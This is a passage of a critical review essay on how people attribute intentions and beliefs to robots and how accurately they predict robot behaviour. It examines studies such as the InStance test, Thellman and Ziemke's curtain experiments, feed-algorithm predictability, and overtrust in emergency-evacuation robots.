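A robot's behaviour can change people's answers on the InStance test within minutes. *Tools and methods to study and replicate experiments addressing human social cognition* (Marchesi, De Tommaso and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment, run in Italy and repeated in Singapore, in which people watched three short documentary films beside the robot iCub. For some of them, iCub said hello, asked their name, made eye contact and responded to events in the films with expressions of sadness, awe or happiness. For the others, it announced that it was calibrating its joints, made repetitive movements and beeped. Everyone took half of the test beforehand and the other half afterwards.

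| What happened between the two halves of the test | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|
| iCub reacted like a person, Italy | 41.7 | 54.1 |
| iCub reacted like a person, Singapore | 42.8 | 48.6 |
| iCub behaved like a machine, Italy | 43.4 | 45.0 |
| iCub behaved like a machine, Singapore | 43.9 | 43.0 |

Scores rose only after the human-like session, and the difference between the two countries wasn't significant. The human-like session combined iCub's greeting, eye contact, voice and well-timed reactions, so the experiment can't show which of them was responsible. An experimenter was controlling the conversation from out of sight.

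People can react to a robot that has no face. Schellen and Wykowska describe mobile rubbish bins that rolled towards litter, twisting and bowing. Children often picked up the litter and put it in, and the bins' designers concluded that the children had understood what the bins intended. But the children might equally have put the litter in because that is what people normally do when they see rubbish next to a bin.

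Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people see human qualities in a thing when they know little else about it, when they badly want to understand it, or when they lack company. If so, people who learn how robots work should explain robots' behavior less by intentions and more by mechanisms. Roselli, Marchesi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The role of prior exposure* with 134 Italian school students aged 18 and 19. The students heard a 45-minute lecture on robots and watched a video of an experimenter operating the robot iCub by remote control, which was meant to show that it had no will of its own.

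After the lecture, average InStance scores rose from 34.5 to 41.7 among students at an art school and from 35.0 to 41.8 among those at scientific and technical schools. When the researchers left out the students at purely scientific schools, the remaining 37, who all had some technical training, scored higher than the art students and rose from 39.8 to 53.9. The paper's abstract therefore links scientific and technical education with more attribution of intentions. But the published averages imply that the 41 students left out scored about 31 both before and after the lecture, lower than any other group, so if training has an effect, it isn't simply that knowing more science raises scores.

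Roselli and colleagues suggest that people come to like things they have encountered before. But the study had no comparison group that skipped the lecture, and the students answered different items before and after it. The video may also have had an unintended effect, because students who had just seen a person steering iCub had good reason to think there was an intention behind it when iCub peeked at an opponent's cards.

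Other evidence on experience is mixed. In the original InStance study, the 17 participants who knew something about robots averaged 36.7 and the rest averaged 41.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Roselli and colleagues mention an experiment in which a short exposure to a robot's repetitive gaze increased attribution of intentions but a long one didn't. A robot cleaner that goes to the kitchen every evening might likewise seem purposeful at first but mechanical after ten weeks.

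Personality seems to matter a little. In Spatola and colleagues' larger sample, people who dislike uncertainty and want definite answers scored slightly higher, with correlations of about 0.2. People who enjoy thinking hard about problems also scored slightly higher, although the researchers had suggested in their introduction that such people would make the effort to find a mechanical explanation.

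Dislike of uncertainty fits what psychologists have found about unpredictable machines. In *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (2010), Waytz and colleagues reported that people attributed more human qualities to a device when they thought its behaviour was unpredictable or had an incentive to predict it well. Friederike Eyssel and colleagues (2011) found a similar effect of unpredictability among people who expected to meet a robot. Schellen and Wykowska also describe a game in which a robot did something unexpected that improved its chances of winning. Some players said they felt deceived, which suggests they saw the robot's behaviour as intentional rather than as a fault.

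These findings count against treating talk of wants and beliefs as a sign that the intentional stance is working. Dennett recommends the stance because it yields good predictions. If unpredictability makes people more likely to attribute mental states, they will do so most when they have been predicting badly. Waytz and colleagues also found that when people thought of a thing in human terms, it seemed more predictable and easier to understand. An owner who decides that her robot cleaner circles in the doorway because it is "looking for the cat" may become more confident about its next move without being right any more often.

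### Accidents that look deliberate

People sometimes see human accidents as intentional too. In 2008 the psychologist Evelyn Rosset gave people sentences such as "He broke the vase" and asked whether the person had acted on purpose. People chose "on purpose" more often when they had to answer quickly, and Rosset concluded that they assume intention by default and have to think briefly to reject it.

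Zerka adapted the method for robots. Her main comparison used answers from 206 members of a Polish online panel. Each saw a picture of a man called Robert, a mechanical robot or a very human-looking robot, then judged whether actions such as "burnt the meal" and "woke the baby up" were done on purpose or by accident. Some had only 2.4 seconds for each answer. Participants judged accidents to be deliberate significantly more often for either robot than for Robert. (Zerka writes at one point in her discussion that this difference wasn't significant, but her analysis shows that it was.) Most answers were still "by accident". Averaged over all three pictures, "on purpose" made up 25 percent of answers without the time limit and 36 percent with it.

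In an earlier experiment by Eisenkoeck and Moore that used only written sentences, participants also attributed more intention to the robot. The kitchen study gives a hint of the same tendency. Students thought a conscious goal was an unlikely cause of a burnt cake, but they rated it likelier when the robot burned the cake (2.3 on the scale of 1 to 7) than when the woman did (1.4).

There is a less interesting explanation for part of this. Suppose that 18 percent of people say that a man broke something on purpose, and that one person in ten finds the same question about a robot so odd that they just guess. The share for the robot would then rise to about 21 percent without any bias towards seeing intention:

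0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 50 = 21.2

In Zerka's pilot study, the nine accidents she later used were judged "on purpose" an average of 18 percent of the time for the man and 22 percent for the robot. Guessing would also explain the effect of the time limit. Under time pressure, people said "on purpose" more often about accidents but less often about acts that are normally deliberate, such as typing an email. If people assumed intention by default, they should have said "on purpose" more often about both.

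The pilot also shows that people don't always see more purpose in a robot's actions than in a person's. For "ignored the question", 57 percent thought that Robert had done it on purpose, and only 26 percent thought so of the robot. For "kicked the dog", the figures were 55 and 19 percent. Zerka left that sentence out of the main study because too many people thought Robert had done it on purpose.

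Even when people call a robot's accident deliberate, they may not be attributing an intention to the robot. Zerka suggests that people expect machines not to make errors, so if a robot breaks a vase, they assume someone built or programmed it to do so, which would be taking the design stance. This would also explain why the mechanical robot and the human-looking one got similar results, although they scored 16 and 84 out of 100 for human-likeness. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi predict that a human-like appearance will make a robot's mistakes look more deliberate. Zerka's result counts against this, but she used still pictures, and a moving robot might have more effect.

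Bad outcomes can influence these judgements too. People tend to say that someone brought about a harmful side effect on purpose, but not a helpful one, even when the person cared about neither. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect. *You Did That on Purpose!* found it for a human and for an android, a robot made to look closely like a person, but not for a humanoid robot that was plainly a machine. In seven experiments with written scenarios, *The impact of action descriptions on attribution of moral responsibility towards robots* (2025) found that people didn't rate a robot's act as more intentional when it turned out badly, even if the text described the robot in mental terms. But *Neural dynamics of mental state attribution to social robot faces* found that emotional information about a robot could increase how intentional people thought it was. Overall, there is real but weak evidence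 that people have a special tendency to see robot accidents as intended, and it depends on what happened and on how people have to answer.

### Do people believe what they say?

None of these measures shows that people think robots really have wants and beliefs. Marchesi and colleagues said so in 2019, suggesting that people may treat robots only *as if* they had mental states. In *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, Datteri (2025) points out that there is a large literature on which mental states people attribute to robots, but few experiments were designed to test whether people think those states exist. He suggests that Dennett's influence may be one reason, since on one reading of Dennett, whether mental states really exist makes no difference to prediction.

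The lecture experiment gives some reason to distinguish describing a robot in mentalistic terms from believing it has a mind. The art and technical students chose more mentalistic descriptions just after watching a video of a person operating iCub. The video seems unlikely to have convinced them that the robot had a mind. They may have been describing the operator's intentions, or they may have grown more comfortable with this way of talking.

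Some people seem to mean it literally when they attribute mental states to robots, such as the many children who told researchers that the robot Robovie had feelings. To find out how common this is, researchers would have to ask people directly and then ask again in different words, because people may not have a settled view until asked. For example, a person could sincerely answer "yes" to "Does the cleaner know where its station is?" and "no" to "Does the cleaner know anything?"

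### Machines that hold a conversation

Most of this research predates robots that can talk fluently about almost anything. Large language models, which power modern chatbots, can hold such conversations, and engineers can connect one to a robot's microphone and loudspeaker. *LLMorphism* (2026) offers a plausible reason to expect this to increase attribution. Until recently, nearly everything that produced meaningful, responsive language was a person, so people may have learned to assume a mind behind the words. The paper cites several studies from 2024 to 2026 in which users attributed mental states to language models, including the capacity to have experiences. Attribution also depends on how someone introduces the system, according to *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025).

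These studies concern software without a body, so they are limited evidence of how people judge a robot that moves as well as talks. In an older study, *Does the Correspondence Bias Apply to Social Robots?* (Edwards and Edwards, 2022), people who heard a robot give a speech inferred that it held the attitudes it expressed, as they did with a human speaker. People make this inference about one another even when they know that someone else chose the speaker's position, so this result isn't strong evidence that the listeners had thought about the robot's mind.

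Whether these attributions are correct is a separate question. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that there is no strong evidence that large language models have the intentionality people ascribe to them. It considers the philosopher Jumbly Grindrod's argument that a model's words can be about things in the world because the model produces them using a link between its internal states and those things. Even if he is right, the words would have intentionality in the philosophical sense of being about something, without the model having any beliefs or intending to refer to anything. Similarly, the word "kitchen" on a road sign outside a restaurant is about a kitchen, though the sign has no beliefs.

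Recent work strengthens the case that people readily attribute mental states to machines, and suggests that fluent speech is a powerful cause. But these studies also measure only what people attribute, not whether they assume the machines are rational or predict their behavior well. Speech could even make people's predictions worse. Suppose a robot cleaner says "I'm just going to finish this room", and its owner expects it to stay. If a language model produced the sentence while separate navigation software was already sending the cleaner to the kitchen, she will be wrong about where it goes next, even though the same sentence from a person would be excellent evidence of what they intended.

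## How accurately people predict a robot's next action

Someone who says that a robot cleaner "thinks the station is in the kitchen" may or may not be able to predict where it will go. To test this, researchers have to record what people expect before the robot moves, then compare it with what the robot does. *Do You See what I See?* (Thellman and Ziemke, 2020) made the most direct attempt, showing 155 people videos of a robot pointing to a hidden ball and using their eye movements to find out which arm they expected it to move.

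### Judging what a robot perceives

People usually know what another person can see and hear, because they have similar eyes and ears. They know, for example, that a friend with her back to a table can't see it. A robot may have a camera in its head, a laser scanner near the floor, both or neither, and its body may not show which. A robot's perceptual beliefs are what it takes to be true based on what its sensors register. Thellman and Ziemke call the difficulty of working out these beliefs the perceptual belief problem. In *The Perceptual Belief Problem*, they argue that people can't make sense of a robot's behaviour unless they can reliably judge what it knows about its surroundings.

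Researchers have adapted a test that psychologists use to study how children understand mistaken beliefs. A child sees someone move an object while another character is away, then predicts where that character will look for it. To answer correctly, she has to set aside her own knowledge of where the object is. *Theory of Robot Mind* (2019) reports two tests of this kind, given to children aged 5 to 7 with a social robot as the character. Most of the 20 typically developing children could attribute a false belief to the robot. So when adults mispredict a robot in such a test, they have probably misjudged what it perceived, rather than failed to grasp that it can be mistaken.

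### The curtain experiment

In Thellman and Ziemke's first experiment, 60 people watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, in front of two baskets. A ball lay in the basket on the viewer's left. An experimenter drew a curtain in front of Pepper and silently moved the ball to the other basket. Pepper then had to answer a question about where the ball was by pointing with one arm. An eye tracker recorded whether participants glanced at an arm before it moved.

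Everyone first watched practice trials. In the second, 20 of the 22 people who glanced at an arm in time chose the correct one. The method could therefore detect predictions, and people evidently expected Pepper to try to answer correctly. Half of the participants then saw an opaque blackout curtain, and the other half saw a transparent shower curtain.

| Curtain | Participants | Glanced at an arm in time | Expected Pepper to choose the old basket | Expected Pepper to choose the new basket |
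|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 30 | 13 | 11 | 2 |
| Transparent | 30 | 10 | 4 | 6 |

When the curtain was opaque, 11 of 13 people expected Pepper to point to the basket where it had last seen the ball. People were split almost evenly when the curtain was transparent.

Thellman and Ziemke conclude that people tend to assume a robot perceives the world as they do. People's predictions with the opaque curtain support this, although someone could make the same prediction just by knowing that cloth blocks an ordinary camera. The predictions with the transparent curtain don't support it, because nearly everyone who assumed human-like sight should have expected Pepper to choose the new basket. But with only ten predictions, the experiment could easily have missed a real tendency. Thellman and Ziemke calculate that they would have needed at least 30 predictions to detect a medium-sized tendency.

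The table can't show how accurate people were, because Pepper had no working vision in the video. Whether a prediction counts as correct depends on what we assume Pepper could see. If it had human-like sight, 17 of the 23 predictions (74 percent) would be correct. If it could see through cloth but not clear plastic, only 6 (26 percent) would be correct.

### The hearing experiment

For the second experiment, Thellman and Ziemke kept the opaque curtain but used containers that made distinctive sounds when someone opened them or dropped the ball in. A person behind the curtain would have known from the sounds where the ball had gone. To do the same, a robot would need a microphone and would also have to connect each sound with a container and realise that the sounds matter for the question.

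Of the 30 new participants, eight glanced at an arm in time, and all eight chose the same one. Thellman and Ziemke conclude that they thought Pepper had heard the ball move, and treat this as their best evidence that people's assumptions about human-like senses are strong. That conclusion requires the eight to have looked at the right arm, on the side of the new container. But in reporting the result, Thellman and Ziemke write that they looked at the left arm, which in this experiment would mean they thought Pepper had heard nothing useful.

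"Left" is probably a mistake, since the whole discussion of the experiment assumes the opposite. But the two readings lead to contrary conclusions about what people expect, and a result from the fourth experiment, described below, fits "left" better than it fits the paper's conclusion.

### Learning from the robot's behaviour

In the third experiment, the participants from the curtain experiment completed five trials. Pepper now behaved in the way people would find harder to predict. It always pointed to the correct basket in the opaque group, as if it could see through cloth, and failed to do so in the transparent group, as if clear plastic blocked its view.

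| Trial | Measurable predictions | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 26% |
| 2 | 22 | 64% |
| 3 | 26 | 73% |
| 4 | 20 | 75% |
| 5 | 26 | 69% |

The improvement was statistically significant, and most of it came after a single demonstration. A sensible observer might well change her mind that fast. Suppose someone in the opaque group starts with a probability of 0.15 that Pepper can see through the curtain. She thinks it will point to the correct basket with probability 0.95 if it can, and 0.20 if it can't, by luck or by some means she hasn't thought of. (These numbers are illustrative.) After one correct answer, her probability that it can see through the curtain is:

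(0.15 × 0.95) / (0.15 × 0.95 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.46

Her forecast that Pepper will point to the correct basket next time rises from 0.31 to 0.54, so she should now look at the other arm. After a second correct answer, it rises to 0.80.

Participants could have learned that Pepper switches arms on each trial, without thinking about its eyesight. This is a simpler explanation than Thellman and Ziemke's, which is that people were "tuning in" to what the robot can perceive. The experimenter moved the ball from left to right in the first trial, from right to left in the second, and so on. A robot that always chooses the correct basket therefore alternates arms, starting with the right, and one that always chooses the old basket also alternates, starting with the left.

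The two explanations lead to different predictions in a new situation. Someone who has learned that Pepper can see through cloth should expect it to find a ball under a napkin, while someone who has learned only that it switches arms has no reason to. Thellman and Ziemke didn't test this. They showed that people quickly stop relying on a wrong first assumption, although about three predictions in ten were still wrong after four demonstrations. Learning this quickly helps people who will share a home or workplace with a robot for months more than it helps someone meeting a robot in a corridor for the first time.

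### Telling people what the robot can sense

In the fourth experiment, 32 people read a description of the robot's senses before each of three trials, to correct any wrong assumptions in advance, and 33 people read no description. Before the trial with the opaque curtain, for example, the first group read that the robot "CAN see through structures that are non-transparent to humans". The other two trials involved a robot that couldn't see through transparent things and one that couldn't locate objects by sound.

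People who had read the descriptions made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63 percent), against 16 out of 36 (44 percent) for those who hadn't. The difference wasn't statistically significant. Thellman and Ziemke suggest that people's assumptions may have been too strong for the information to change, and conclude that telling people about a robot's senses might not help much.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the benefit runs from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 41, so there could be no benefit or a very large one. In the trial with the opaque curtain, the informed group did better by 42 points, which was significant on its own but would narrowly miss the stricter threshold for three tests at once. The wording may also have been part of the problem, because "non-transparent to humans" takes a moment to work out and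 participants had to apply it to a moving scene.

The group without information also provides a rough check on the hearing experiment. It made 36 predictions, or about 12 in each trial. If these people had predicted as the earlier participants did, about 7 of the 36 predictions would have been correct if everyone thought the robot could hear the ball, and about 19 if everyone thought it couldn't. They got 16 right, which is closer to the second figure. This comparison is inconclusive because people may have learned something from the first two trials before the noisy one, but it makes the hearing result too doubtful to support a claim about how strongly people expect robots to have human senses.

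### What the eye movements leave out

On average, only 38 percent of participants glanced at an arm in time in each trial, and in the hearing experiment, 27 percent did. The others may have had no expectation, or may have had one without moving their eyes. If those who glanced in time were the most confident, the results describe confident people better than people in general.

The sample is also small, so the result of 11 out of 13 for the opaque curtain is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 55 to 98 percent. Eye movements also don't show how sure someone is. A person who is 55 percent sure that Pepper will raise its left arm may glance at that arm in the same way as someone who is 99 percent sure.

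Researchers have had trouble with indirect measures of belief before. *A second look at automatic theory of mind* reports eight studies of a different test, which had seemed to show that adults automatically keep track of what others believe. That test's results turned out to depend on the timing of an unrelated attention check. Thellman and Ziemke's test doesn't have that flaw, but it is still indirect, because it uses a glance at an arm to infer what a person thinks the robot believes.

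All the participants watched videos of one kind of robot, and their average age was in the mid-twenties. Thellman and Ziemke expect the results to hold more widely, because a review of two decades of research found that people's ability to infer a character's belief hardly depends on whether the character is a puppet, a drawing or a real person. The review gives good reason to expect that people can reason about what other robots believe, but less reason to expect them to judge those robots' senses equally well, since a child doesn't usually have to work out whether a puppet can see through a curtain.

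### Beliefs about other people's beliefs

Thellman and Ziemke's participants had to judge what Pepper believed about a ball. Sometimes an observer also has to judge what a robot believes about someone else's mind. In *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf distinguish first-order beliefs, which are about the physical world (the ball is under the red cup), from second-order beliefs, which are about mental states (a person wants to deceive the robot). Thellman and de Graaf argue that robots act mainly on first-order beliefs and have no working understanding of other minds, so people who attribute second-order beliefs to them may expect too much.

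*Does the Robot Know It Is Being Distracted?* (Thellman, Koenders and colleagues, 2024) tested this online with another 155 people. In the video they watched, a humanoid robot kept track of a ball under one of two cups while a person deliberately distracted it and moved the ball. Nineteen percent of participants predicted that the robot would still find the ball. The researchers took this as a sign that these participants thought the robot knew what the person was trying to do.

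Participants could have reached that prediction in other ways. Some may have thought the robot had a second camera or could hear the cups move, and others may just have guessed. If 38 percent of participants chose between the cups at random, half of them, or 19 percent of the whole group, would have picked the right cup. People who predicted success also didn't rate the robot's ability to reason about others' beliefs any differently when asked directly, which counts against the researchers' interpretation.

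However, when participants later played a game of dividing resources with a virtual version of the robot, those who had expected the robot to find the ball were less willing to accept its unfair offers. They may have thought that a robot able to see through a trick would know when it was being unfair, or that it was more capable in every way.

Other participants saw the robot find the ball. In a questionnaire afterwards, they credited it with more second-order reasoning, but they didn't play the game differently. Used alone, the questionnaire and the game would have led to opposite conclusions about whether the demonstration changed people's view of the robot.

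People can also fail to notice when a robot does keep track of their beliefs. In *Using Theory of Mind and Transparency for collaboration with social robots* (Hellou, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2025), 98 people solved a task with a robot in person. The robot detected and corrected false beliefs in one group, but followed the other group's mistaken instructions. Both groups attributed mental states to the robot to a similar degree and trusted it about equally. If a user doesn't realise that a robot checks her instructions against what she is likely to know, she won't expect it to object the next time she makes a mistake.

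### Are robots harder to predict than people?

The curtain and cup experiments didn't include a person in the robot's place, so they can't show whether robots are harder to predict than people. Tidoni, Holle and colleagues (2022) made that comparison in *Human but not robotic gaze facilitates action prediction*, using the direction of an agent's gaze as a simple cue. In six experiments, participants saw a human, a humanoid robot or a triangular lectern turn towards something. They had to report only the direction in some experiments, and in others what the agent was looking at or what it was going to do, such as grasp an object or speak.

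Participants were nearly always right. In the experiment on grasping and speaking, after the researchers excluded five people who did very badly, about 97 percent of answers were correct, and humans and robots differed in speed but not reliably in accuracy.

| Question | Human | Robot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it looking at the object? | 681 ms | 723 ms | 42 ms |
| Is it going to grasp the object? | 627 ms | 650 ms | 23 ms |
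| Is it going to speak into the microphone? | 457 ms | 481 ms | 24 ms |
| Is it looking up? | 425 ms | 466 ms | 41 ms |

Tidoni and colleagues conclude that people find it harder to work out what a robot sees or intends than what a person does. The last row makes this less certain, because participants were slower for the robot even when they only had to report a direction. The researchers suggest that participants may still have wondered what the robot was looking at, since a microphone had hung above its head. Robot eyes may also be harder to read. When the question was whether the agent would speak, people were quickest with the lectern, at 435 milliseconds. This is unlikely to be because they understood its intentions better than a person's, and they probably just noticed which way it tilted.

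A delay of 20 to 40 milliseconds is small, since a pedestrian walking at normal speed covers only about 3 to 6 centimetres in that time. The 97 percent accuracy isn't a good guide to daily life, because participants knew from the instructions that a look towards the object meant grasping. A real robot may turn its head towards a cup to map the room, or it may have cameras that let it reach for the cup without turning its head.

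*Body Form Modulates the Prediction of Human and Artificial Behaviour* (Scandola, Cross and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up with 465 people, found that people understood better what a humanoid robot was going to do when it had only one object to interact with. Removing the second object made no difference for the lectern. People therefore have less need to read a robot's face when they can rule out most of its options in advance.

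Predicting the timing of an action is a separate problem. Saygin and Stadler (2012), in *The role of appearance and motion in action prediction*, showed 16 people short videos of familiar actions, such as drinking from a cup or wiping with a towel. After at least half a second, the screen hid the action for 400 milliseconds. The action then resumed at the right point in the movement, too early or too late, and participants judged whether the timing was right.

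The videos showed a woman, an android that looked like her, and the same android with its skin removed, exposing its wires and metal joints. The android made identical movements with and without its skin, so the researchers could separate the effect of appearance from that of motion.

| Agent | Action resumed too early, but people judged it on time | Action resumed too late, but people judged it on time |
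|---|---|---|
| Woman | 31% | 41% |
| Android | 33% | 38% |
| Bare robot | 43% | 35% |

Averaged over the two kinds of mistake, people did about equally well with all three agents, but their mistakes differed between agents. Saygin and Stadler suggest that people continue the movement in their minds while they can't see it, and do so more slowly when the agent looks like a machine. An observer who imagines that the robot's hand has moved only a little way behind the screen will accept an action that resumes too early as correct but easily notice one that resumes too late.

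With only 16 participants and four actions, the result is suggestive at best. Participants also did barely better than chance when the timing was right, whichever agent they were watching. If the effect is real, a worker could know exactly what a bare metal arm will do and still expect it to arrive slightly later than it does. The same arm with a human-like cover might surprise her less.

### Predicting a robot and finding it predictable

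Many researchers ask people how predictable a robot seems, which is much easier than testing their predictions. *Data underlying the article* (Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues, 2021), which describes a dataset from a video study, distinguishes the ability to predict a robot's actions from the judgement that the robot is predictable. In the study, participants watched a robot act and either saw the event that prompted the action or didn't, because there was no such event or because something blocked their view of it.

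People rated the robot as less predictable and less competent when they couldn't see what it was responding to. The lower competence ratings were partly associated with the lower predictability ratings. A robot that responded to a hidden event may have been working perfectly, but viewers couldn't tell it from one that had moved for no reason.

A robot can seem more or less predictable than it is. For example, a robot cleaner might stop whenever the neighbours' dog barks at a pitch its owner can't hear. She finds it erratic, although it follows a simple rule and she could predict it if she knew when the dog barked. Another owner may find his cleaner very predictable because it has never done anything that seemed odd to him, yet he might do no better than chance if asked which room it will clean next. Ratings of predictability are useful for studying whether people feel at ease with a robot,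 but they can't replace a record of how often people's predictions were correct.

### Three conditions for predictability

The best evidence on why people can predict some machines and not others comes from research on software. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) studied the algorithms that decide which posts appear at the top of a social media feed. They argue that people can accurately predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions.

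| Condition | What it requires | A ranking that meets it | A ranking that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | The idea behind the algorithm comes readily to mind | Most likes | Most first-person pronouns |
| Compact | People can grasp it as a single idea | Writing quality | A complicated mixture of views, likes, retweets, toxicity and factual tone |
| Aligned | People and the algorithm apply the idea in the same way | Most recent | Most likes, with random errors added |

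These conditions depend on how the behaviour looks to people, not on how complicated the algorithm is. Nobody could follow the calculations of the large language model that rated the posts for writing quality, but people have a fair idea of what good writing is. Counting pronouns is simple, but hardly anyone thinks of it.

Popowski and colleagues tested the idea on 1,250 people and 25 ranking algorithms, some of them deliberately odd. Each person studied a feed of political posts ranked by one algorithm, with no description of how it worked. They practised predicting which of two posts the algorithm would rank higher and learned after each answer whether they were right. Then they made further predictions without feedback.

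People predicted correctly 85 percent of the time for the five algorithms that met all three conditions, and 54 percent of the time for the other 20, where guessing would give 50 percent. The two groups' scores did not overlap, with a low of 79.6 percent in the first group and a high of 61.6 percent in the second. Meeting only one or two conditions brought no detectable benefit.

The main difficulty was working out the algorithm's rule for ranking the feed. People who identified it completely were right 97.5 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for those who got it completely wrong. When likes, views and similar counts did not affect the ranking, 44 percent of people still thought they did, because people expect a feed to use them. More than 50 participants described adding factors to their theory after practice questions had proved it wrong. Some ended up with a list of factors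 and no account of how they combined, which is hard to refute and of little use for prediction. The same is true of an observer's explanation of a robot if the observer accounts for each turn it makes by attributing another belief to it.

Some people predicted well for the wrong reason. One woman predicted that her algorithm would rank the shorter post higher and was right 87 percent of the time, although the algorithm used a formula based on likes, retweets and views. Shorter posts happened to score well on that formula in this collection. Her rule might have failed with other posts, just as an owner's rule about the kitchen would fail if someone moved the robot's docking station to the bedroom.

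The study has limits as a test of the theory. The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met which conditions, and they treated each condition as either met or not, though they accept that real cases lie on a spectrum. They also took the posts from the top and bottom of each ranking, which makes the choice easier than it would be between two similar posts. However, these limits do not easily explain the gap of 18 percentage points between the worst of one set and the best of the other.

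### From feeds to robots

Popowski and colleagues didn't study robots, but their conditions apply to several of the robot cleaner's habits. Returning to recharge when the battery is low meets all three. Its owner readily thinks of the battery, recharging is a single idea, and the robot registers being at the station when she would say it is there. Avoiding drops meets the first two conditions but fails on alignment if the robot treats a black rug as a drop. Choosing the next room by combining dust readings, the time of day and wireless signal strength isn't compact.

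Applying the theory to robots in this way assumes that people can see what the robot is responding to. Participants in the feed study could see each post's text, date and number of likes. Thellman and Ziemke's participants knew what Pepper was trying to do and could see the ball, but they didn't know whether Pepper could see it. A robot might meet all three conditions and still surprise people because they don't know what it has detected.

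It also assumes that the form of the task doesn't matter much. People in the study chose between two posts, so they could be right half the time by guessing. A robot in a living room has many possible next acts, and an observer may need to predict when it will act as well as what it will do. Each ranking in the study followed a fixed rule, whereas a robot may act on a map it stored last month, and its makers may change its software overnight. Participants could also practise with immediate feedback, unlike people who meet a delivery robot on the pavement.

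These differences suggest that we should expect less than 85 percent accuracy from people who meet a robot without training, even if the robot meets the conditions, but they don't make the theory wrong for robots. The study also somewhat supports the view that people can predict a complicated machine from its regularities alone, since participants could do well without supposing that the algorithm wanted or believed anything.

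### Which errors researchers have measured

A forecast about a robot can go wrong in four ways, and researchers have most directly studied mistaken views of the robot's beliefs. The curtain experiment shows that people's first guess about what a robot perceives can be badly wrong if its senses are unusual, and that a few demonstrations help. But the experimenters decided what Pepper could "see", and nobody in these studies compared people's predictions with what a working robot's cameras and microphones had registered.

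Researchers have paid less attention to mistakes about a robot's goal, because the experiments largely revealed the goal. Pepper had to answer a question, and Tidoni and colleagues told participants the few things the agents might do.

The good evidence on people's mistakes about how a machine chooses comes from a study of feeds, not robots. Saygin and Stadler tested a very small group and measured a different kind of mistake, about when a movement will reach a certain point. An experimenter could apply the feed study's method to robots by letting people watch a robot cleaner choose between two rooms, then asking which it will choose next.

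The robot experiments have not measured overconfidence. Thellman and Ziemke could have asked people how sure they were, as Dunning and colleagues did with predictions about roommates. If each of the 23 people who made a measurable first prediction had been 80 percent sure of it, they would have expected about 18 correct predictions in total. That confidence would have been well calibrated for a robot that saw as people do, because 17 predictions would have been correct, but only 6 were correct for the robots that Thellman and Ziemke showed them.

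## Errors of trust, suspicion and blame

Wrong expectations about a robot matter most when people act on them. Someone who expects too much of a robot may follow it when she shouldn't, and someone who suspects it of bad intentions may turn down a harmless offer. People often make these mistakes simply because they don't know what the robot can do, rather than because they treat it as if it had a mind.

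The owner of a robot cleaner might leave a glass vase on the floor because she thinks the cleaner will want to avoid breaking it. Or she might assume that its sensors detect glass, which is a mistake about its design rather than its wishes. The vase breaks in both cases, so the outcome doesn't show which assumption she made. To show that attributing mental states to a robot causes such mistakes, an experimenter would have to change how far people attribute them without changing what they know about the robot's abilities, and then count the mistakes. Few researchers have done this.

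### Following a robot that has already erred

Overtrust means relying on a robot more than its performance warrants. *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes the best-known demonstration, a staged fire. A robot led each of 26 people to a conference room, guiding half of them well and half badly. According to Georgia Tech's account, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot that guided badly went into the wrong room and drove in a circle twice. A hidden researcher was steering it.

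While the participants were busy behind a closed door, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, they saw the robot, now brightly lit, pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, which had exit signs. All 26 followed the robot, although the researchers had expected people who had watched it go wrong to ignore it.

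The researchers then tried to make the robot's failings more obvious in smaller variations with 16 more people. In some, the robot stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down, and in others it pointed to a dark room with furniture in the way. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of all 42 participants followed the robot, 2 waited beside it and 3 left through the marked exit. Everyone in the main experiment followed the robot, so 11 of the 16 people in the variations must have followed it too.

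These people may not all have trusted the robot too much. Half of the original 26 had seen it do its job perfectly. The way back led through smoke, so another exit might have looked safer no matter who recommended it. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, reports that participants gave the emergency low ratings for realism and that few of them noticed the exit sign. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers themselves suggested participants may have followed the robot out of politeness, or because they thought they had to in order to complete the experiment. Only 13 people were in the group that saw the robot err, so the true rate of following it after an error could be as low as 75 percent.

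Wagner told Georgia Tech that people seem to believe such robots "know more about the world than they really do", but people can make the same mistake about a map. The robot was also labeled "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side. Someone who takes the design stance will assume that a device with this label works, as she would with a fire extinguisher, without needing to attribute beliefs to it. The researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure. Because they didn't vary how much of a mind it seemed to have, their experiment gives no reason to think that people trusted it because they attributed a mind to it rather than for one of these other reasons.

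### When fewer people follow

In computer simulations, people react more sharply to a robot's mistakes. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people found their way out of two virtual mazes and chose each time whether to use a robot guide. A good guide reached the exit within 30 seconds, while a poor one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit. After poor guidance, people's reported trust fell by 53 percent, and it closely matched their decisions about whether to use the robot again.

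Wagner (2021), in *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, reports figures from a later virtual evacuation in which some participants met a robot that led them to an exit, while others met a series of robots that each pointed them to the next.

| What participants had seen | Followed a robot that led the way | Followed robots that pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
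| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd running the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd running the other way | Under 12% | 3% |

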